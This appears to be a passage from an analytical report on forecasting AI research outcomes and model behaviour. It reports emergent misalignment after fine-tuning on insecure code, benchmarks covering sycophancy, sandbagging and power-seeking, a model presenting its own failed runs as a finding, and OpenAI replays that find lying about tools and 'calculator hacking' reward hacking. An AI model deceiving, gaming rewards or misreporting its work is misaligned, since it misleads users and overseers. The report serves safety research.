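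Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the fall, since reviewers gave the two groups nearly the same scores for faithfulness to the original idea and code quality. Luck probably explains a little of it. The AI ideas that researchers happened to receive had an average expected effectiveness of 6.00, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the first study, so new ratings would probably have been lower even without any experiments. But this accounts for at most about half a point of the nearly two-point fall.

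Some AI ideas had looked good partly because they proposed impractical experiments. One, "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", called for native speakers of several languages to rate a model's answers, and an early reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. To save time and money, the researcher who carried it out had a language model rate the answers instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human ratings. Researchers replaced the proposed human evaluation in this way for six of the AI ideas and none of the human ideas. Leaving out those six did not change the conclusions.

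A bigger reason was that the early reviewers often rated an idea on the assumption that it would work. One wrote that an AI idea's outcome was "pretty hard to predict" but that the idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. Such a forecast leaves out the probability of success. Later reviewers could see the results. On their form, a 3 for effectiveness meant that a method was mostly on a par with existing ones, and a 5 meant mixed results. The AI ideas averaged 4.13, which suggests that a typical one brought little or no improvement, and the human ideas did not do much better.

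The early ratings were also poor predictors of which individual ideas would do well. The correlation between expected and later effectiveness was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ideas, where 1 would be perfect and 0 means no linear relationship. Reviewers did predict the average effectiveness of the human ideas almost exactly. With so few ideas, the study could have missed a modest real correlation, but its results give no reason to think that picking the highest-rated ideas would have worked much better than picking at random.

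### Choosing the better of two ideas

Scores from 1 to 10 are subjective even when they are given after an experiment. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked a more objective question, which was which of two ideas would do better on a given set of benchmarks. For example, if the ideas are two methods for getting a model to break its safety rules, the better one is the method that succeeds more often.

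They built the pairs from conference papers in four steps:

1. A language model extracted the methods that each paper compared and their results.
2. It wrote a summary of each method, with instructions to leave out the results. For older methods it worked from the original papers, because a paper often describes its rivals briefly and perhaps unfairly.
3. The researchers paired methods only within the same paper, since different papers may use different settings.
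4. The method that won on more benchmarks counted as the better one. The researchers dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks.

Students then checked the 1,585 test pairs against the papers. The share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5% over four rounds.

The main danger was that the model might have seen the results in training. Wen and colleagues used GPT-4.1, which had a knowledge cut-off of 1 June 2024, so they included at least one idea published after that date in every test pair. Their system could also search for related papers, but only those from before the cut-off. These precautions help, but the wording of the summaries could still have contained hints, because the summaries came from papers that reported the results. The researchers tested for such shortcuts and found, for instance, that adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did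 not lead the system to choose them, although the system did slightly favour longer descriptions.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 chose correctly in about 52% of pairs. After Wen and colleagues fine-tuned it on 6,000 earlier pairs, it reached 77%. Training it on its own written reasoning gave no improvement, so the successful version answers without an explanation. The 52% score may understate the untuned model's ability, because the researchers showed it each pair in both orders and counted any inconsistent answer as wrong. Guessing at random each time would score only 25% under this rule.

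Twenty-five experts, five for each of five topics, judged the same 45 pairs of ideas as the fine-tuned system. The system was right on 64.4% of the pairs, and the experts' majority vote was right on 48.9%. Using only the best expert on each topic, chosen after the fact, gave 60%. The system's lead over the majority vote was only seven pairs, 29 correct against 22.

The experts agreed with the majority of their group 75.1% of the time. Wen and colleagues compare this with agreement between conference reviewers, but each expert's vote counts towards the majority. Five people tossing coins would agree with their majority about 69% of the time, so the experts had little shared intuition about which ideas would work.

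The cleanest test used unpublished ideas from the execution study, whose results no model could have read. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with the existing method it was meant to improve on, which left 33 pairs after they removed ties. The system got 21 right, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. A forecaster who always picked the existing method would also have matched the system if the new idea had lost in 21 of the 33 pairs.

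There is good evidence that a model can learn to rank published ideas, but only weak evidence that it can rank unpublished ones. Published papers are also an unrepresentative sample of research ideas, because researchers often don't write up the ones that fail.

### Later tests of research forecasting

A follow-up, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), supports the finding that training on past results helps. It used outcomes from public leaderboards and found that small fine-tuned models matched or beat frontier models. The paper did not measure how much such a model would help researchers choose between their own ideas.

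*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) notes that in several earlier studies, language models picked the better of two ideas more often than chance. Those findings are more encouraging than Wen and colleagues' results for untrained models. The paper gives models the harder task of estimating the score an idea will achieve before anyone implements it. A numerical estimate is more useful than a ranking because the better of two ideas may still be worse than what a researcher already has.

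In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a model read a field's papers up to a certain date and proposed up to five ideas, and a judge model checked whether later papers had pursued them. The older model Qwen2.5 scored higher than GPT-4.1, but its forecasts were also broader, and Li and colleagues could not tell how much of its lead came from that. Rescher described this trade-off, in which a vaguer forecast is more likely to be correct. Popularity is also an imperfect sign of quality, since many researchers can pursue an idea that fails.

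Wen and colleagues and the leaderboard study both suggest using their predictors to reward AI systems for better ideas. That would test a predictor much more severely than these studies did. Wen and colleagues found that their predictor tends to favour complex and specialised ideas, and its accuracy fell to about 61% on pairs where such a preference would give the wrong answer. A system rewarded by the predictor could learn to make its ideas sound complex, much as the programs trained against KataGo learned to exploit its blind spots.

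### AI systems judging their own work

Language models were poor judges of ideas in the 2024 study by Si and colleagues. The best AI judge agreed with the reviewers' sorting of good and bad ideas 53.3% of the time, slightly less than the reviewers agreed with each other. It had picked the accepted paper from pairs of conference submissions 71.4% of the time, but the conference had announced its decisions before the model's release, so the model may have learned some of them in training.

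Those models are now old, but newer ones have related problems. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work in November. None met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

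Other researchers had already found that models favour their own output, but the reason was unclear. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that a strong model might prefer its own answers because they are better. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites studies in which the preference persisted after researchers accounted for quality. A model might also favour its own text because it is more familiar, or because the model writes in a style it rates highly. If the human work in Epoch AI's tests was better, quality can't explain the preference there. The main caveat is that Epoch AI's own staff set the standard for "better".

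How much a model's general preference for its own work matters depends on what the model is judging. If it ranks 200 ideas that it wrote, the preference raises all their scores and may leave the order unchanged. If it compares its ideas with a researcher's, or decides whether its own idea is good enough to try, the preference could waste months of work.

Judges can also misjudge novelty. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that language model reviewers pay too little attention to novelty compared with expert reviewers. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 overestimates the novelty of minor variations on existing work.

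A model may even misread an experiment it has run. In an earlier round of Epoch AI's tests, which covered 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. They also found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into practical experiments. The AI ideas from 2024 had a similar weakness.

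### Ideas that no expert could assess

Experts could understand all of the ideas in these studies. Si and colleagues limited the ideas to prompting techniques that one person could test in three months, and stopped one project because the idea was too vague to carry out. After execution, the AI ideas averaged 4.73 for novelty on a form that defined a 5 as different from existing work but too incremental to justify a paper on its own. The studies therefore show that experts forecast badly even when they understand an idea and it is only slightly new. They provide no direct evidence about ideas that experts can't understand, although it would be surprising if experts forecast those better.

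People can sometimes test a research idea without understanding it. A company could test an incomprehensible training method by using it and measuring the resulting model. But a person or an AI system must be able to carry out the idea, and the measurement must capture what people care about. A benchmark score could miss a harmful side effect that nobody thought to look for.

A trained predictor has this problem too. Wen and colleagues' system learned from ideas that researchers had written, understood and published, so an idea beyond researchers' understanding would be very different from its training data. When Wen and colleagues trained the older GPT-3.5 on the same pairs, it reached only 53.7% accuracy. They suspect this was partly because its knowledge of AI research stopped in 2021. If a three-year gap in knowledge can lower accuracy that much, a predictor may do badly on ideas that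 depend on discoveries nobody has made.

Ordinary research would also be slow to reveal such errors, because people rarely test ideas they expect to fail. Si and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning ideas at random, so some poorly rated ideas were tested too. A good idea can otherwise go untested, as Tsimerman's idea for the unit distance problem did.

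## Predicting what fine-tuning will do to a model

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset, usually to make it better at a particular job. The results can be hard to foresee, even though developers can test the model beforehand and read every training example, which might make forecasting easier here than for a proof or the success of a research idea. Almost nobody seems to have foreseen the result of a 2025 experiment that used a dataset of short computer programs.

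### Training on insecure code

Jan Betley of Truthful AI, a nonprofit research group, and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and an assistant supplied code with security flaws, without mentioning them. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also praised the Nazis and said that AIs should enslave humans in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers named this emergent misalignment, meaning bad behaviour across many areas that appears after fine-tuning on data with a narrow flaw. *Nature* later published a version of their paper.

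The researchers found the effect by accident while studying how well models can describe themselves. The fine-tuned model rated its own alignment at only 40 out of 100, so they looked for misbehaviour. The model refused their first request, for a napalm recipe, but gave malicious answers to innocuous questions, such as what to do when bored.

The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% on a larger set, while the original model almost never did. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) suggests that the gap comes from how the researchers selected questions, since they had fixed the larger set of 48 in advance. For a forecast about new questions, 5.9% is probably the better starting point.

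Control experiments narrowed down the cause. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Owain Evans, director of Truthful AI, said that the misalignment went away when the team removed the flaws from the code, and mostly went away when the user in the examples asked for insecure code, for instance for a computer security class. The misalignment therefore seems to depend on examples in which the assistant deceives a trusting user. Weaker models generally changed much less. GPT-4o mini showed no misalignment unless the researchers asked it for code.

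Evans thinks an assistant that is malicious about Python but kind about everything else would be a strange character, rare in the text that models learn from. Training may therefore produce a generally bad assistant more easily than one that is bad only about Python. This explanation fits the controls, but Evans does not consider it complete, and it came after the result was known.

Researchers know about emergent misalignment but still can't easily predict where it will appear. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found that training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance had a larger effect than training on insecure code. In the same paper, a model trained to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned by the paper's measure. But Evans describes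 an Anthropic experiment in which a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks developed many unrelated kinds of bad behaviour.

### What researchers had expected

Before publishing, Betley and colleagues surveyed researchers who did not know the results, according to a post by Evans quoted in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025). The researchers read a long list of possible experiments and outcomes, with the real ones hidden among them, and judged how surprising each would be. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

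This is better evidence than people's memories of what they expected. After the announcement, a number of people on Twitter said the result was obvious, but Zvi Mowshowitz argues in his post *On Emergent Misalignment* that most of them were misreporting what they had expected.

The survey was small, though, and it measured surprise rather than probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score from it. If the respondents also found most of the invented results surprising, their surprise at the real ones would be less informative. But the list made their task easier, because judging a described outcome takes less imagination than thinking of it.

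### Turning the problem into thousands of questions

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces AlignmentForecastBench, a benchmark for this kind of prediction. Each question names a model, a dataset and a failure mode (a type of bad behaviour). The forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will make the failure meaningfully more common. For example, a forecaster might estimate how likely GPT-4.1 is to become more deceptive after training on flattering business advice.

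The benchmark has more than 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), power-seeking, sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability) and refusing reasonable requests.

Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 examples of one flaw in one field, such as invented statistics in medical answers. GPT-4o wrote these examples, and GPT-5 kept only those that had the flaw but would be unlikely to be flagged by a safety reviewer. Six datasets contain accurate answers about subjects such as astronomy, as controls. The other 16 come from two public collections of ordinary training data, Dolci and UltraChat, in which the researchers replaced between 0% and 50% of the examples with flawed ones.

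To measure a failure mode, the researchers gave each model 200 multiple-choice questions before and after fine-tuning. Each question had four options, and exactly one was misaligned. In one question, a user wants to put all their savings into high-risk investments and asks the model to agree that this is smart. Three options advise caution and the fourth congratulates the user. The model answered each question 20 times, and its score was the share of times it picked the misaligned option.

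A failure "emerged" if the increase passed two tests. It had to be statistically significant when the researchers compared the model's answers question by question. It also had to be larger than a threshold

τ = μ + Kσ

where μ is the average change in that model's score after fine-tuning on the six harmless datasets, σ is the standard deviation of those changes, and K is a multiplier. The researchers set K separately for each model so that harmless datasets would cross the threshold at most 5% of the time. Suppose μ is 0.4 percentage points, σ is 0.3 and K is 4. The threshold is then 1.6 points, so an increase from 3% to 4% would not count even if it was statistically significant.

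The comparison with harmless data is important because some of what looks like emergent misalignment could be a general side effect of fine-tuning. *Position* (2026), a critique of misalignment research, reports an experiment in which a model was fine-tuned on data about aesthetic preferences. By a measure based on that of Betley and colleagues, 5.9% of its coherent answers then counted as misaligned, the same figure as for insecure code on the larger question set. The models and questions differed, so the match may be a coincidence.

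Chen and colleagues held out the five most capable models and nine of the datasets for testing. Each of the 426 test questions paired one of these models with one of these datasets, so a forecaster had to extrapolate to a stronger model and new data at the same time. The failure emerged in 95 of the questions (22%).

Even the most capable of these models were much weaker than the frontier models that made forecasts about them. The benchmark therefore tests whether lessons from weak models carry over to stronger ones, but it does not test forecasts by an evaluator less capable than the system.

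### Which forecasters did well

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model about to be fine-tuned | 0.448 |
| Frontier models, prompted directly | 0.48–0.65 |
| An open model fine-tuned on past outcomes | 0.682 |
| Frontier models shown results from weaker models | 0.72–0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given four signals | 0.785 |
| Decomposed forecaster, using the same four signals | 0.801 |

The directly prompted models received 100 training examples, a definition of the failure and a description of the target model. Claude Opus 4.6 did best among them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 performed at about chance on a version of the test in which half of the failures emerged.

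Chen and colleagues' decomposed forecaster had a Brier score of 0.134. Failures emerged in about 25% of the training questions, and forecasting 25% every time would have scored about 0.17 on the test. With the four signals, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the risks almost as well as the decomposed forecaster, but its probabilities scored 0.206, which is worse than forecasting 25% every time.

### How the decomposed forecaster works

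The forecaster uses four signals, all available before anyone fine-tunes the target model on the new data:

- **Base rate:** how often this failure emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs on other datasets and weaker models.
- **Coherence:** how consistently and deliberately the dataset pushes towards this failure. GPT-5 samples 100 to 200 of the 1,000 examples and writes a short report on any bad patterns. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reads the report with some raw examples and gives a score from 0 to 100, averaged over five readings.
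- **Spillover:** the dataset's highest coherence score for any of the 16 failures. This reflects the finding that a dataset with one flaw can cause many kinds of misbehaviour.
- **Starting rate:** how often the model picks the misaligned option before fine-tuning.

A logistic regression combines the signals into a forecast probability. It multiplies each signal by a weight learned from the earlier runs, adds the results to a constant to get x, and outputs 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

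Suppose a company plans to fine-tune a model on tax advice that flatters the user and wants to know whether the model will become more deceptive. Chen and colleagues fitted the weights below, but the signal values are invented. Each signal value is the number of standard deviations above or below the average in the training data.

| Signal | Invented value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
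| Constant | – | – | −1.97 |
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Coherence | 0.8 | −0.50 | −0.40 |
| Spillover | 1.0 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| Starting rate | −0.5 | −0.19 | 0.10 |
| Total (x) | | | 0.61 |

The forecast is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.61)), or about 65%. If the company replaced the data with honest tax advice, coherence would fall to −0.9 and spillover to −1.0, making x −3.34 and the forecast about 3%.

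The weight on coherence is negative because coherence and spillover are almost the same measurement, with a correlation of 0.97, and the regression uses one to correct the other. The negative weight is therefore not evidence that data aimed at deception make deception less likely. The forecasts were just as accurate without coherence.

The base rate alone had an AUROC of 0.713, higher than that of any directly prompted frontier model. But it can't help choose between datasets, because it gives the same forecast for all of them. Within a single failure mode, it did no better than chance. Adding the starting rate raised the average AUROC across failure modes to 0.70, and reading the data as well raised it to 0.79.

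The forecaster is much weaker at telling models apart, because the starting rate is its only signal that depends on the model. Leaving the starting rate out of the full forecaster lowered its overall AUROC by only about 0.015. In the training runs, up to 40% of the variation in whether failures emerged depended on the combination of model and dataset. The forecaster could probably have identified insecure code as dangerous, but not have predicted that training on it would change GPT-4o so much more than GPT-4o mini.

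The AUROC of 0.801 is also less certain than 426 questions would suggest, because the questions come from only 27 fine-tuning runs and six of the nine test datasets are versions of UltraChat. When Chen and colleagues split the models and datasets at random in 200 other ways, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90.

### Trying the data on weaker models first

A developer could instead fine-tune cheaper, weaker models on the same data and see how they change. When Chen and colleagues gave such results to three frontier forecasters, their AUROC rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. Most of the improvement came from the first weaker model, and adding more than about seven helped little.

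A developer can try the fine-tuning data on a weaker model first instead of the system itself. This works badly when a failure depends on an ability that the weaker model lacks. Evans suspects that weaker models changed less after training on insecure code partly because they didn't understand what made the code deceptive. A developer who tried the data on GPT-4o mini first would have had little warning of how GPT-4o would change.

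### Asking a model about itself

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) found some evidence that a model may be well placed to forecast its own behaviour. They trained models to predict features of their own answers, such as whether the next number they added to a sequence would be even. Evans, one of the researchers, explained in an interview with Filan (2025) that the researchers chose questions without an objective answer so that different models would respond differently.

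They then trained other models on the same facts and compared their predictions with each model's predictions about itself. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. Training on more examples did not close the gap, which suggests that each model could use information about itself that was hard to learn from its past answers.

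The ability was limited. Before this training, models did little better than always guessing the most common answer. Even afterwards, they could not predict features of longer outputs, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would give in to a user's pressure. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. Binder and colleagues admit that for the simple tasks where self-prediction worked, anyone could run the model and look at its answer.

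Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict its own behaviour by internally simulating its answer. If so, it would be simulating its current network, whereas a forecast about fine-tuning concerns a network that doesn't exist yet. When they changed GPT-4o's behaviour with more fine-tuning, its predictions matched its new behaviour (35.4%) better than its old behaviour (21.7%), but it made those predictions after the change. Simulating the current network instead of the fine-tuned one may be why self-forecasting had an AUROC below 0.5 in the benchmark, although Chen and colleagues point out that the models forecasting themselves were also weaker forecasters in general.

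### Measuring a model's reaction to the data

A forecaster with access to a model's internal activity can estimate, before training, how fine-tuning will change the model's traits. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, looked for directions in a model's activity that correspond to traits such as malice, sycophancy and making things up. They found each direction by comparing the model's average activity when it showed the trait with its average activity when it did not. They then measured how much further a dataset's answers lay along that direction than the model's own answers to the same prompts. The larger the difference, the more the trait tended to increase after fine-tuning. The method covers only traits that someone has chosen in advance.

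In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried a method that doesn't need examples of each trait. Before any fine-tuning, they averaged the model's activity on the training examples. They then added a multiple of this average to the model's activity while it answered test questions, and treated its answers as a forecast of what the fine-tuned model would say.

The datasets made a model favour a certain animal, place or politician, even though people and language models had removed everything that seemed related to it. A keyword search and a reading by GPT-4o found nothing suspicious. The table shows how often the model Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

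| Favourite | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. The Reagan forecast had the right direction but missed most of the change, and the New York forecast had the wrong direction. The researchers also tried adding different multiples of the average and reported the best result. In a real forecast, they would have had to choose the multiple in advance.

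They also forecast how often the model would give unsafe answers after fine-tuning, compared with 40.75% of the time before. Their forecasts for two datasets of code were more accurate than assuming no change. Their forecasts for two datasets of ordinary instructions were less accurate than assuming no change, because they predicted increases of 6.5 and 11.35 percentage points when the actual increases were 1.1 and 4.1.

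These results are too mixed for a developer to rely on. Still, the method sometimes detected an influence that a reader could not see. Chen and colleagues' forecaster would probably miss such an influence because it depends on reading the data. The method's main practical drawback is that outsiders can't apply it to models whose internal activity is private.

The OpenAI researchers who studied bad advice found a feature of GPT-4o's activity that is associated with toxic characters and was active in every misaligned model they examined. In some cases, the researchers could tell from this feature during fine-tuning that a training procedure was causing misalignment before it showed in the model's sampled answers. That could help a developer stop early, though the model would already have started to become misaligned.

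### From multiple choice to conversation

A model that picks the right option on a test may still behave badly in a long conversation, where nobody lists the options, so Chen and colleagues call their questions a proxy. Their only test in open-ended conversations was indirect. They used the forecaster's signals to find and delete 244 of 1,000 UltraChat examples, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the rest, and had GPT-5.5 question the resulting model in 1,500 conversations of up to 30 turns each. GPT-5.5 then rated how concerning the model's behaviour was, from 1 to 10.

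The average was 2.82 for the original GPT-4.1, 2.95 after fine-tuning on all the data and 2.91 after fine-tuning on the filtered data. The improvement from filtering could easily be due to chance. On the multiple-choice questions, filtering reduced misalignment slightly, but deleting 244 examples at random reduced it more for this model. UltraChat had caused little misalignment to begin with, so even a useful filter would have had little to remove. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether the forecasts hold for conversations, and developers don't yet have good evidence that they do.

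Open-ended answers are also hard to score. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that several harmless, real-world datasets appeared to cause emergent misalignment in a small model, Qwen3-4B. People who read the answers found that the usual scoring method had overestimated the effect by counting types of response that did not fit the definition.

### Failures that nobody listed

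Every question in AlignmentForecastBench specifies the failure to look for, which gives the forecaster a large part of the answer. A developer fine-tuning a model on insecure code in 2024 might have asked whether it would write more insecure code or help with dangerous requests, and the napalm test would have been reassuring about the latter. Few would have thought to ask which historical figures the model would invite to dinner, but Betley's model answered that question with a list of leading Nazis.

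The data can also be hard to judge one example at a time. In a later experiment, Evans and colleagues assembled 90 facts, such as a person's favourite music, that were each harmless alone but together matched Hitler's biography. A reviewer checking each fact separately would find nothing to remove. Someone who read them all might recognise the pattern, but would still have to predict how fine-tuning on the facts would change the model.

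Chen and colleagues suggest using the spillover signal to forecast whether a dataset will cause *any* misalignment. Across their datasets, the signal correlated at 0.79 with the number of failure modes that emerged. They propose testing this by leaving some failure modes out of the forecaster's training and checking whether it still predicts misalignment when those failures emerge. Such a forecast would be less informative because it would not identify which failures to look for, but a developer could use it to decide which datasets need a wider search before anyone uses the fine-tuned model.

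## Replaying past conversations through an unreleased model

A developer that has finished a model can run it instead of inferring its behaviour from the training data, but choosing the inputs is difficult. Safety tests often use prompts that researchers wrote, or picked because earlier models had failed on them. A model that fails 5% of those prompts won't necessarily misbehave in 5% of users' conversations.

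In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation. The company takes real conversations that people had with an older model, deletes that model's last reply, and has a candidate model (finished or nearly finished, but unreleased) write a new one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well these replays forecast the rates of different behaviors after release, such as how many replies in 100,000 will contain hateful content.

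### The five steps

1. **Sample conversation openings.** The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the released model. They keep everything up to and including the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. **Regenerate the reply.** The candidate model answers the message, in conditions as close as possible to the real product.
3. **Audit the replies.** An automated system searches them for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
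4. **Freeze the forecasts.** The researchers add any new misbehaviour to their list, fix the instructions for a grader (a model that labels each reply) and count. If the grader flags 25 replies in 100,000 as hateful, the forecast is 25 per 100,000.
5. **Compare after release.** The same grader, with the same instructions, labels real conversations with the new model.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. OpenAI removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the results apply mainly to ordinary chat.

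For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm. The other nine mostly concern deception and similar faults, such as inventing a tool's results. GPT-5 Thinking did the grading.

### Three preregistered hypotheses

Williams and colleagues preregistered their forecasts and statistical tests for GPT-5.4, recording them publicly before looking at the results. They compared replay with two baselines. One assumes no change from the rate they had measured for the previous model, GPT-5.2. The other uses OpenAI's existing safety tests, difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.

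The difficult prompts give a failure rate on the test, not in real use. To estimate the real rate from the test rate, the researchers fitted a line for each category to the logarithms of the two rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Each line had only three points, which is a weak basis for a forecast. GPT-5.4 failed none of the difficult prompts about non-violent crime, and the forecast from the fitted line was 0.7 per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4, and replay had forecast 12.0.

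| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Replay is more accurate than assuming no change | Not supported: better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66) |
| Replay is more accurate than the difficult prompts | Better in 6 of 9 categories and on average (p = 0.047) |
| No new kind of misbehaviour occurs in more than about 3 in 100,000 conversations | The audit of real conversations found none |

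The second result is weaker than it looks. OpenAI registered its first forecasts on 6 March, before GPT-5.4's release, but replaced them on 20 April, after the release, with forecasts from a more realistic version of the replay. The team first looked at the outcomes the next day, so the outcomes could not have influenced the new forecasts. The researchers then found and corrected an error that had made the difficult prompts look worse. The p-value was 0.13 with the original forecasts, 0.006 with the replacements and 0.047 after the correction. Williams and colleagues say that the final figure should not count as confirmation.

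The third result depends on the researchers' assumption that the audit would detect any behaviour that occurred at least ten times. A behaviour at the threshold rate would occur about 20 times in 700,000 conversations. If the audit can miss behaviours that common, finding nothing is less reassuring.

### Predicting changes without beating "no change"

Replay was much better than the difficult prompts at predicting whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. The researchers compared the two methods on nine categories of harmful content over three model changes: from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, to GPT-5.2 and to GPT-5.4. In 13 of these 27 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay got the direction right in 12 of the 13, and the difficult prompts in 7.

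Nine of the 13 cases are retrospective, because only four concern GPT-5.4. Three of the six misses by the difficult prompts were ties, because no model had failed any test prompt about extremism, so the test could not indicate a direction. Without those three cases, replay scores 9 out of 10 and the difficult prompts score 7 out of 10.

Replay can predict these changes well and still not beat the assumption that nothing changes, partly because the 13 cases are ones where the rate did change, and a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on those. For GPT-5.4, replay had a smaller error than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less.

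Before release, a developer knows which categories replay predicts will change, but not which ones actually will. In the published figures, replay predicted that 12 of the 27 cases would change by a factor of at least 1.5. It got the direction right in 10 of those, but only 7 changed that much. These results are probably a better guide than "12 out of 13" to how far a developer can trust a predicted change.

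The predicted direction of a change comes from comparing two replays, one for each model, so an error that affects both equally cancels out. Replay put GPT-5.2's harassment rate at 37.6 per 100,000, far below the real rate of 56.0. It then forecast 36.5 for GPT-5.4, again far below the real rate of 63.4. Assuming no change did better because it started from GPT-5.2's measured rate of 56.0.

One possible correction is to multiply the old model's real rate by the ratio of the two replay rates. This would have given about 54 for harassment. For hate, it would have given 31, closer than replay's 25 to the real rate of 39. It would have made some other forecasts worse, such as the one for sexual content.

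Finally, the average gives more weight to common misbehaviour. For their statistical tests, the researchers used a logarithmic score, based on how probable each forecast made the number of cases they later counted:

−[r ln p + (1 − r) ln(1 − p)]

where p is the forecast rate and r is the real one. Lower is better. The table shows the rates per 100,000 replies for six of the 20 categories, as Williams and colleagues report them. The last column is replay's score minus the score for no change, in millionths, so a negative number favours replay.

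| Category | Replay | No change | Real rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 | −974 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 22.6 | 45.0 | 17.6 | −103 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 | −60 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 | +76 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 | +570 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 | +996 |
| Total for all 20 categories | | | | +646 |

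Three categories nearly determine the result. Replay correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, which no simple baseline could have done, but its losses on fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed that gain. The p-value comes from reversing the sign of each category's difference in every possible combination. In 66% of the combinations, the average was at least as favourable to replay as the real one. With so few influential categories, the test could easily have missed a real advantage, so the result doesn't show that replay is worse than assuming no change.

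Over 60 forecasts for three models, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The wide range of the categories makes this less impressive. They run from about one to several hundred cases per 100,000 replies, so any forecaster who knew which were common would get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for a forecast of no change.

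### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, which used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) classes this as reward hacking, which means earning reward in training in a way the developer did not intend. Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in ChatGPT conversations from these releases.

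When OpenAI replayed older conversations through GPT-5.1, its automated audit found calculator hacking. If OpenAI had run the audit before the release, it would have found the behaviour in time. This is the best evidence that replay can reveal a novel output, because the behaviour didn't have to be in the old conversations. The older model's users had asked ordinary questions, and GPT-5.1 answered some of them in a new way. Unlike the fine-tuning forecasts, replay didn't require anyone to think of the failure first.

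The evidence still comes from only one case. That case was fairly easy because the behaviour was common and OpenAI already knew about it when it ran the audit.

Replay did much worse at forecasting how common calculator hacking would be in GPT-5.4. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. To measure such errors, Williams and colleagues divide the larger rate by the smaller:

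error = max(forecast / real, real / forecast)

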